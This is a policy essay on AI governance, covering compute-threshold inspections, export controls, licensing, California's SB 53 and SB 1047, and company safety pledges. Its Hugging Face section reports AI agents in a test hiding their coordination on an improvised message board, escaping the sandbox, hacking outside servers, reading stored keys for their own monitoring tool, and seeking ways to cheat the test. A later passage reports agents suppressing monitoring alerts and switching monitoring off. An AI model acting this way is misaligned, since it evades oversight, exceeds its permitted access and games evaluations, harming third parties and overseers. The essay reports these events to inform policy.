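s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

Suppose the world has 10 million H100s and the limit is 10^26 FLOP. Shavit's guarantee applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit, since a fingerprint saved before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. If the illegal second half takes 30 days at full speed, it occupies about 38,600 chips, or 0.39% of the total. A chip that saves a fingerprint every ten days on average has a 95% chance of saving at least one in that time, so q, the share of all chips that hold proof of the violation, is about 0.37%. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of catching the run need to check about 630 chips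 a month.

| Limit on a training run | Chips used for the illegal part | Inspections a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 38,600 | 7,600 | 8 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,860 | 76,000 | 76 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 386 | 760,000 | 760 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 39 | 7.6 million | 7,600 |

Shavit's own estimate for a limit of 10^25 FLOP was 232 inspectors, because it assumed chips three times as fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons, had about 280 in 2021. So the staffing is realistic for very large training runs, but not if the limit has to keep falling because better methods achieve the same dangerous ability with less compute. If efficiency tripled each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 took about 1.7 × 10^23 by December 2026, or 22 of Shavit's faster chips running for a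 month. With sixfold yearly gains, it took two of those chips for a month.

Shavit anticipated this, acknowledging that the proposal depends on the most dangerous models continuing to need large-scale training, and that researchers disagreed about whether they would. Shavit expected new dangers to appear first in the largest training runs, where a few inspections are enough.

The larger practical obstacle was that important parts of the scheme didn't exist. Nobody had a proven way to distinguish a true transcript from a forged one, and researchers had already fooled an earlier method. The chips also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some would have to be exempt. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware for metering compute on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. On that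 schedule, if chipmakers had started in March 2023, the hardware would have become widespread between late 2028 and early 2031. Logging software for existing chips might have come sooner, but a government that adopted the whole scheme immediately would probably still be waiting for it to be ready.

The directory was the practical part, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips suitable for training AI efficiently, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production. A directory started in January 2024 would now be missing very little. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold before January 2024 make up at most about 7% of all the computing power sold by December 2026.

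### One training run, several buildings

The executive order covered machines "physically co-located in a single data center". It would not have covered two sites with 60,000 H100s each, even if one company used both for the same model.

Splitting a training run across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips constantly exchange updates. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each update is about 200 gigabytes, so two sites that exchange updates after every ten-second step need a connection of 160 gigabits a second. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining the results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same sites need about 0.3 gigabits a second, which an ordinary business internet connection can supply. However, the model usually learns somewhat less from each computing operation.

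The public examples of split training runs are small so far. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Training such a model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. A company that secretly scaled this up would still need tens of thousands of chips, the electricity to run them and staff who kept quiet. Splitting a run therefore defeats a rule applied to one building at a time, but is much less effective against a directory of chips and their owners. Shavit's inspections would still work if the inspectors treated all the sites, or all the companies that might be cooperating, as one pool.

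### Can a capable model already fit on an unwatched cluster?

On 5 December, within a day of Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, backslashN called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. The post's example is Plan A, a proposal for a coordinated slowdown in which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. By the post's account, publication would be safe under Plan A because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use those advances. If smaller clusters are enough, publication helps people whom nobody is watching. Another commenter concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

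Vladimir Nesov, whose estimates of Anthropic's training compute had been too high, replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Suppose Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the methods developed since then are three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Both figures are guesses, but they let us roughly calculate how many H100s could train such a model in 180 days at 40% utilization.

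| Yearly efficiency gain | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2029 | Falls to 16 chips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 16,000 | 5,400 | 1,800 | 600 | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 16,000 | 2,700 | 450 | 74 | 3.9 years |

The worry is already right about the executive order's threshold, which was six times higher than the figure in the first column. MIRI's proposed threshold would hold for some years, but it would require monitoring a great many small laboratories. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an agreement built on legal bans and verification would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. They add that new development methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist.

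A second reply is that training one model is only part of the work. Developers also need chips for experiments and for running the finished model. Suppose a secret project has 2,048 H100s and a model that uses 450 billion parameters for each token, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4 models. Each token then takes 9 × 10^11 FLOP to generate. At a fifth of full speed, the chips could run about 4,500 copies at 100 tokens a second each. A company with a million such chips could run 2.2 million copies. The secret project is very unlikely to overtake that company, but 4,500 copies hacking around the clock could do plenty of damage. So the reply is convincing about a race to build the most powerful AI, but much less convincing about misuse.

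The total supply of chips is also a weaker safeguard while so many chips are outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. It expects their share to rise and thinks total chip production may then limit their growth. For now, monitoring only these developers would probably miss more than half of the hardware.

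Limits could also apply to something other than operations. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage. Developers can't use more efficient methods to avoid such a limit, as they can with a compute threshold, because a better model has a lower loss however little compute it took. But Anthropic's Kaplan notes that loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning stage, and inspectors can't determine it from electricity use. They would need access to the model itself, which the inspections in Shavit's scheme were meant to provide.

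### Four years of chip controls

Of all these measures, only export controls have been in force continuously since before the 2023 debate. The October 2022 rule aimed to keep advanced chips from China's military and surveillance agencies. Shavit hoped that American firms could eventually resume sales if Chinese companies proved that they used the chips only for agreed purposes. Instead, Washington has repeatedly revised which chips and buyers the controls cover.

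| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that exceed limits on both processing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips |
| October 2023 | No more exemption for fast chips with slower connections |
| January to May 2025 | The Biden administration issues a rule limiting chip sales to most of the world; the Trump administration withdraws it before companies have to comply |
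| April to August 2025 | The government blocks sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allows them again |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | New limits on sales to third-party data centres abroad and on remote access to advanced chips |

The last change came three years after Egan and Heim pointed out, in 2023, that Chinese organisations could legally rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. Members of Congress introduced a bill on the subject in July of that year. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting, which they thought would push China towards its own suppliers and cost American companies business. They preferred customer checks, partly because a cloud company can cut off a suspicious customer, while nobody can recall an exported chip. This is the clearest regret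 in the history of the controls, because a cheap and reversible fix was available throughout those three years.

CNAS estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they would form a cluster above the executive order's threshold.

### What DeepSeek proves about the controls

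DeepSeek trained V3 in about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export rule. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips less than half as quickly, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China until the October 2023 revision. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, scored higher on Epoch's index than o1-preview, the reasoning model OpenAI had released just over four months earlier.

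People who think the controls failed can point out that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, got close to the frontier with permitted hardware, and may even have become more inventive because hardware was scarce. Barnett traced 17 of the improvements used in DeepSeek's V3 and found that the company had developed five. That count may be too high, since companies tend to cite their own work. But Barnett also found that many improvements need only a handful of chips to develop, and concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

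People who think the controls worked can answer that V3 mainly shows how badly the first version was drafted. V3 was trained on a chip that the government had failed to restrict, so it isn't evidence of what happens when a chip is restricted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. V3's low compute was also less surprising than it seemed. Threefold efficiency gains would have cut the compute for a GPT-4-level model to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2024, and V3 took 3.3 × 10^24. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend.

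The second argument is the better one, but it supports only a modest claim. Controls on chips can reduce the compute available to a rival, and efficiency gains limit how many months that is worth. If a follower has one tenth of the leader's compute and identical methods, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the follower's lag is

lag in years = ln(10) / ln(g).

Sixfold efficiency gains and threefold compute growth each year together produce eighteenfold annual growth, and at that rate a tenfold shortage of chips causes a lag of just under ten months. Copying the leader's methods or distilling its models shortens the lag. An official who hoped in 2022 that such a shortage would keep China several years behind was therefore relying on much slower progress than followed.

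The latest measurement is consistent with this. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best model with freely available weights at cybersecurity tasks, and that it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. By the same formula, that lag implies roughly a fivefold shortage of effective compute. The measurement covers only one kind of task and only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an unreleased model from November that scores well above Fable 5.2, its best public model, so the lag behind American companies' internal models is probably longer.

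Nobody can observe how far behind China would be with unlimited access to American chips. Given the shortage Liang described, the gap would probably be smaller, perhaps by several months. Those months are valuable in cybersecurity if defenders use them to find and fix flaws before a freely downloadable model can exploit them, but they are much less useful to a government that treats the lead as permanent.

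## Would licences, safety duties and company commitments have held up?

Licences, safety duties and company commitments regulate what a developer does, so they depend less on compute than thresholds or chip controls do. They have aged better, but most were based on the mistaken assumption that a model becomes dangerous when its developer releases it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into another company's servers while OpenAI was still testing them. California's AI safety law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. The stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 probably would have required a report, if the models were large enough for it to apply, but it might not have prevented the attack.

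### The licensing debate of 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency that would cover "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and take licences away from companies that broke safety standards. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that a developer can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly once others can copy them. They therefore proposed safety standards, enforcement powers that might include licences, and registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building.

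Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argued against licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The commission has issued more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally received theirs in return for promises about fairness and diversity of voices. Over the years the industry persuaded officials to weaken those conditions, but the licences continued to protect their holders from competition. Wheeler expected AI licences to enrich the largest companies in the same way.

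He also pointed to models that anyone can download. The commission once shut down a pirate radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a cheap transmitter, and Wheeler thought "pirate AI" would be just as easy to set up. It was also unclear what a licensed developer should have to prove, since AI was changing too fast for settled standards. But Wheeler agreed with Altman that the country needed standards and a new agency. He wanted the standards to apply to everyone, with no licence reserved for a few companies.

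### A licence by another name

Congress never created the agency. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

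| What people expected of licensing in 2023 and 2024 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hope: officials could stop a model they thought dangerous | Yes. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days |
| Hope: a specialist agency would apply known safety standards | No. The Commerce Department used powers meant for exports |
| Fear: licences would protect the largest companies | Little sign of it. The best-known interventions held back Anthropic and OpenAI |
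| Fear: freely available models would escape | Yes. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July without needing American permission |
| Fear: officials would fix standards too early | No. They have published hardly any |

The government thus gained a licensing agency's strongest power, the power to refuse, without the published rules that both Altman and Wheeler wanted. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, developers can't prepare for the tests, and outsiders can't tell whether the 19 days prevented any harm or whether officials treat all companies alike.

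An agency with published standards would probably have done better than this improvised system. Whether it would have done better in July depends on when a company would have needed the licence. Altman's words "any effort" could include training and testing. The 2026 framework lets officials examine a finished model shortly before release, so they learn little about the security of the building where the developer has been testing it for months.

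### What happened at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers to download. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in an environment it believed was sealed. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first trouble came in May, when agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) began using a file server in unexpected ways to communicate with one another.

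*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were getting onto the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July agents caused an outage on the file server, then left the test environment through a different flaw and attacked Hugging Face.

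The models ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI they read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also got into the systems of at least two other services' customers. The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. It announced the incident on 21 July, and conceded in August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

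Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. There are no reports of injuries. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, so OpenAI's carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the incident fell outside SB 53

Pho reports that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report within 15 days.

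| Kind of incident under SB 53 | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury | No. There was no reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage | No. The known damage was far smaller |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but without reported injury |
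| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguably |

Only the last kind, deception, can apply without actual harm. A lawyer for the state could point to the hidden message board and the stolen monitoring keys. OpenAI's lawyer could answer that finding a gap in a security barrier isn't deception, that OpenAI had set up the test to provoke hacking, and that copying four code repositories is far from a catastrophe. California evidently didn't think the clause applied.

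The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle. The law requires reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and merely encourages them for smaller ones. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used to train the two models, so outsiders can't tell whether they were above the threshold. Even if both were, the requirement of injury or catastrophe would have ruled out the first three kinds, and the fourth would have remained doubtful. The definition of harm was enough on its own, so it explains more than the compute threshold, which Anthropic's McCandlish blamed.

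The July 2025 draft of SB 53 contained a better definition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that draft required a developer to report a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". The cost to Hugging Face of rebuilding its machines would probably have counted. The draft also applied the compute test to the company instead of the model, so a developer that had trained one model above 10^26 operations, as OpenAI very probably had, would also have had to report incidents involving its smaller models.

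Legislators removed both features that September to satisfy opponents, according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. This is a clear case of regret, since the better wording was already in the bill and would have required little more than extra paperwork from companies.

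### The vetoed bill, applied to the same facts

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. According to Pho, Wiener said after the attack that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Readers can check that claim against the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds together were harder to meet than SB 53's compute threshold alone. If OpenAI's models used too little compute or cost too little to train, and weren't modified versions of a covered model, SB 1047 wouldn't have applied to them either.

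SB 1047's definition of an incident would have been much more useful, if the models were large enough for the bill to cover. It included any event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" because, for example, a model acted on its own without a user's request or a developer's controls failed badly. Both happened in July. The critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure, didn't have to occur. When a model escapes a test and seizes control of another company's servers without instructions, that is fairly good evidence that it could do the same to a water utility, though OpenAI could have argued that stealing code from Hugging Face made no such disaster more likely.

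| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Likely effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours, with no actual harm required | Within 15 days, usually only after injury or catastrophe | SB 1047 might have produced a warning before the attack |
| Shutdown | The ability to stop the model and all its copies, with written conditions for doing so | None | Small, since OpenAI could already have stopped the test |
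| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Uncertain. The first audit might have come after July |
| Ban on unreasonable risk | Covers use and release, but exempts training and "reasonable evaluation" | None | Small, because OpenAI was testing |
| Risk from internal use | Covered by the general duty of care | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | SB 53 might have told officials something, but not necessarily in time |
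| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation that causes harm | $1 million per violation | SB 1047 gave a stronger reason to be careful |

The deadline is the most promising of these. The 72 hours would have started when OpenAI learned of an incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the alert of 27 June qualified, the attorney general would have received a report by 30 June, three weeks before OpenAI told the public and probably before the attack. If the escape in late May qualified, the report would have arrived a month earlier. A report after the attack would have added little, because OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

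An early report helps only if several people then act on it. Suppose there was a 50% chance that OpenAI's staff would have recognised the alert as a reportable incident, a 30% chance that officials would then have responded before the attack, and a 60% chance that their response would have stopped the test. The chance of preventing the attack is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 9%. These figures are invented, but only very optimistic ones would put the chance above 50%. The on-call staff didn't think the alert was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have reported it to the attorney general either.

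The shutdown duty in SB 1047 would probably not have helped, because OpenAI's staff could already have ended the test on 27 June and chose not to. A "full shutdown" under the bill also meant stopping a model's training and every copy the developer controlled, including those that paying customers were using, and few employees would do that over an odd message board. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a similar remedy in an AI Kill Switch Act that cited the incident.

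SB 1047 required developers to specify in advance when they would shut a model down, which could have been more useful than the shutdown switch. A rule such as "stop the test if a model reaches the open internet" doesn't depend on an official reading a report. An internal team had noticed a model doing this in May, so the rule would only have had to make somebody act. But the bill let each developer choose its conditions, and OpenAI might not have chosen that one. A law that required developers to stop a test under a few named conditions would probably have had the best chance of preventing the attack, but neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 named any.

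Wiener is therefore right that the vetoed bill was better on reporting, for models large enough to be covered. His case on prevention is weaker, because the bill's central prohibition exempted reasonable testing. Its drafters wanted to encourage tests, which was sensible in 2024, when tests were mostly used to find dangers and rarely caused any. California could still have argued that a test in an insecure environment wasn't "reasonable".

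In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe to act, but he wanted rules that were based on evidence about where AI was heading and could keep pace with it. A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same compute threshold as the vetoed bill but fewer duties. He said it "does a little, not enough", according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

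### OpenAI's request and California's lawsuit

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models during training and evaluation, making developers monitor those models for serious incidents, and requiring better cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

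This improves on SB 53 because it covers the right period and doesn't wait for an injury. It would have included the attack on Hugging Face. It would not clearly have included the message board or the 956 passwords and keys that the agents read inside OpenAI, because OpenAI doesn't count as a third party in its own incidents, even though these were the kinds of event that could have given a warning.

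OpenAI may also gain commercially from the change. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one executive says that large companies can absorb the cost of such safeguards but smaller competitors may not be able to. Wheeler had the same fear about incumbents, and the cost of OpenAI's own security work gives it some support. But a small company whose models can hack 41 servers needs a secure test environment as much as a large one does. Monitoring costs could rise with the danger of the test instead of being the same for everyone.

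California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older law. His office opened an investigation in September and later issued a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers or obstructs the public at large (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices.

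California argues in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

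The suit shows that a state can act against a developer whose conduct falls outside its AI law. It also shows a drawback of relying on general law, since Bonta filed it 118 days after OpenAI's announcement and was still asking for basic facts. SB 1047 would have given his office the company's full safety protocol and auditor's report on request. In the Carnegie Endowment study *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own precautions while the state checks their claims, but concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

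The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This behaviour comes closer to SB 53's fourth kind of incident than the July attack did. Whether it counts would still depend on whether the agents deceived anyone and whether catastrophe became materially more likely, and the developer is the first to judge both.

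### Anthropic's promises, from 2023 to 2026

Company policies avoided several of these problems because they didn't need a legislature to define danger in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

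| Promise in 2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Test models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every three months | Changed in October 2024, when Anthropic extended the three months to six |
| Apply level 3 safeguards when a model needs them | Kept in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 |
| Protect level 3 models from theft, including by insiders | Narrowed in May 2025, to leave out sophisticated insiders |
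| Pause if abilities outgrow safeguards | Dropped in February 2026 |

Anthropic said it made the first change because testing every three months had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. That is plausible, though a longer interval is riskier when progress is accelerating, as it was by then.

The release of Claude Opus 4 is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can work. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could have waited for proof. The achievement is less impressive because Anthropic had relaxed the security standard about a week earlier, which made the commitment easier to keep.

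Later models have continued to meet the lower threshold. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats the model as able to help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. In November Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't reached the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

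Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitment, the promise to pause, in version 3 of the policy and gave several reasons. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a risk threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. One company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, and if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

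According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. By November an independent tester ranked its best public model first, so the first condition was arguably met. The second depends on the judgement of people who would lose out by stopping. METR reviewed Anthropic's July assessment of the risk from misaligned models and agreed with its best guess that the risk was low. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

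The argument about stopping alone is serious, but it was just as strong in 2023, when competition was already fierce. A promise to pause when safeguards fall behind is only worth making if the company will keep it when rivals don't stop. Anthropic either misjudged its willingness to do so or expected governments to bind its rivals before the promise became hard to keep. It still halted some training in 2026, months after giving up the promise, so an embarrassing incident seems to have influenced it more than a written commitment would have.

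### When the law enforces a company's own rules

SB 53 is meant to make company promises more reliable. Since January 2026, it has required each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The developer chooses what the framework contains and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The first public test concerned OpenAI. In May the company published a Frontier Governance Framework, which promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then found no such tiers in the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, quotes OpenAI as "confident" that it complied. OpenAI assessed the models under its older Preparedness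 Framework, but the Midas Project points out that this framework has no category for loss of control.

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI left out the assessment most relevant to the July attack. The attack happened after the GPT-5.6 preview, so a proper assessment of loss of control in June might have drawn attention to the escapes staff had already seen, or it might only have produced a reassuring risk tier. The largest possible fine for three violations is $3 million, which is trivial for a company reportedly valued at around a trillion dollars.

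ARI, an advocacy group, had warned in November 2025 that SB 53 included no systematic check on compliance, and that enforcement would rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is roughly how this case came to light. Independent audits would have been a better way to find missing assessments, and the bill included them until September 2025.

Making promises binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. There is no evidence that the law caused this, and Anthropic gave other reasons, but a lawyer would have noticed that the state could now enforce the old wording. A minimum standard set in law would remove that incentive, because a company could not lower its obligations by rewriting its policy.

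## Was it better to wait for more evidence?

Waiting was probably right for measures with large downsides, such as a worldwide cap on training compute, but probably wrong for measures with small downsides that would have kept later options open, such as a record of who owns advanced chips. Doing nothing is also a choice with its own regret, though it attracts less blame because nobody has to enact it.

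Both sides of the argument can recommend waiting, but they disagree about what should go ahead while the evidence comes in. A legislature can hold off on a law, or a company can hold off on building a model. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence (AI far more able than people) has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely.

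### What an early rule can cost

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on a public road. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines, but versions of the rule held back light motor cars until 1896. American lawmakers made a similar mistake when they set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP while expecting the industry's training runs to keep growing.

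Other legal categories could age just as badly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn against labelling whole fields such as insurance or hiring "high-risk", because the tasks in those fields range from deciding claims to reading scanned text.

Early controls can also block useful things nobody has thought of yet. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

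Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI licences and limits on open models would leave a few companies supplying everyone. A flaw in one model would then affect every product built on it, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. There is little evidence of this so far, because the US government's best-known interventions held back the largest companies.

A premature bill may also use up political support. Kohler and Klaus (2024) say in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that SB 1047 exposed divisions among people who work on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that sceptics of catastrophic risk formed a camp largely while opposing the bill. Some were companies with money at stake, but others thought the state was restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people could reject. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted, because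 California passed SB 53 a year later, and New York and Illinois followed.

That year is also a fair test of whether waiting produces better rules, which it can do only if lawmakers use the new evidence. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 partly because he wanted rules based on evidence. Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 showed how capable a model could be when trained with about one twenty-fifth of the compute in the bill's threshold. California still wrote the same threshold into SB 53.

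### GPT-2, the precaution that looked unnecessary

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is often cited as an example of excessive caution. It released versions with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters between February and November. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the time between releases allowed OpenAI to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Most of the fake news and spam that OpenAI had feared did not appear.

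OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers because of the delay. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many accused the company of creating hype and complained that they couldn't replicate or check its work. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which staged the release of its own model, Grover. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

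Other groups worked out how to build GPT-2 even though OpenAI held back the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, so voluntary restraint among a few groups had held for about six months. One independent researcher, Conor Leahy, had planned to publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI, but decided against it after talking to the company and others. Such conversations were awkward because they involved unreleased work, and OpenAI's staff often didn't know whom to contact.

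OpenAI's partners used the time to learn things that mattered later. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but judged that this wasn't good enough to use alone. When few articles are machine-written, such a detector can be wrong about most of the ones it flags. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones, so 84% of the flagged articles would be human-written.

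OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later described the company's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to an old belief that AGI would arrive in a single jump. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, disagreed. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the release "foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment", which means releasing models gradually and learning from each step. Brundage's account fits the events better, since OpenAI released four versions in nine months and studied each one.

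The strongest argument for waiting is that a law against misuse written in 2019, when GPT-2 came out, would probably have aimed at the wrong harms. When OpenAI later reviewed two years of experience with GPT-3 and other models, it found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

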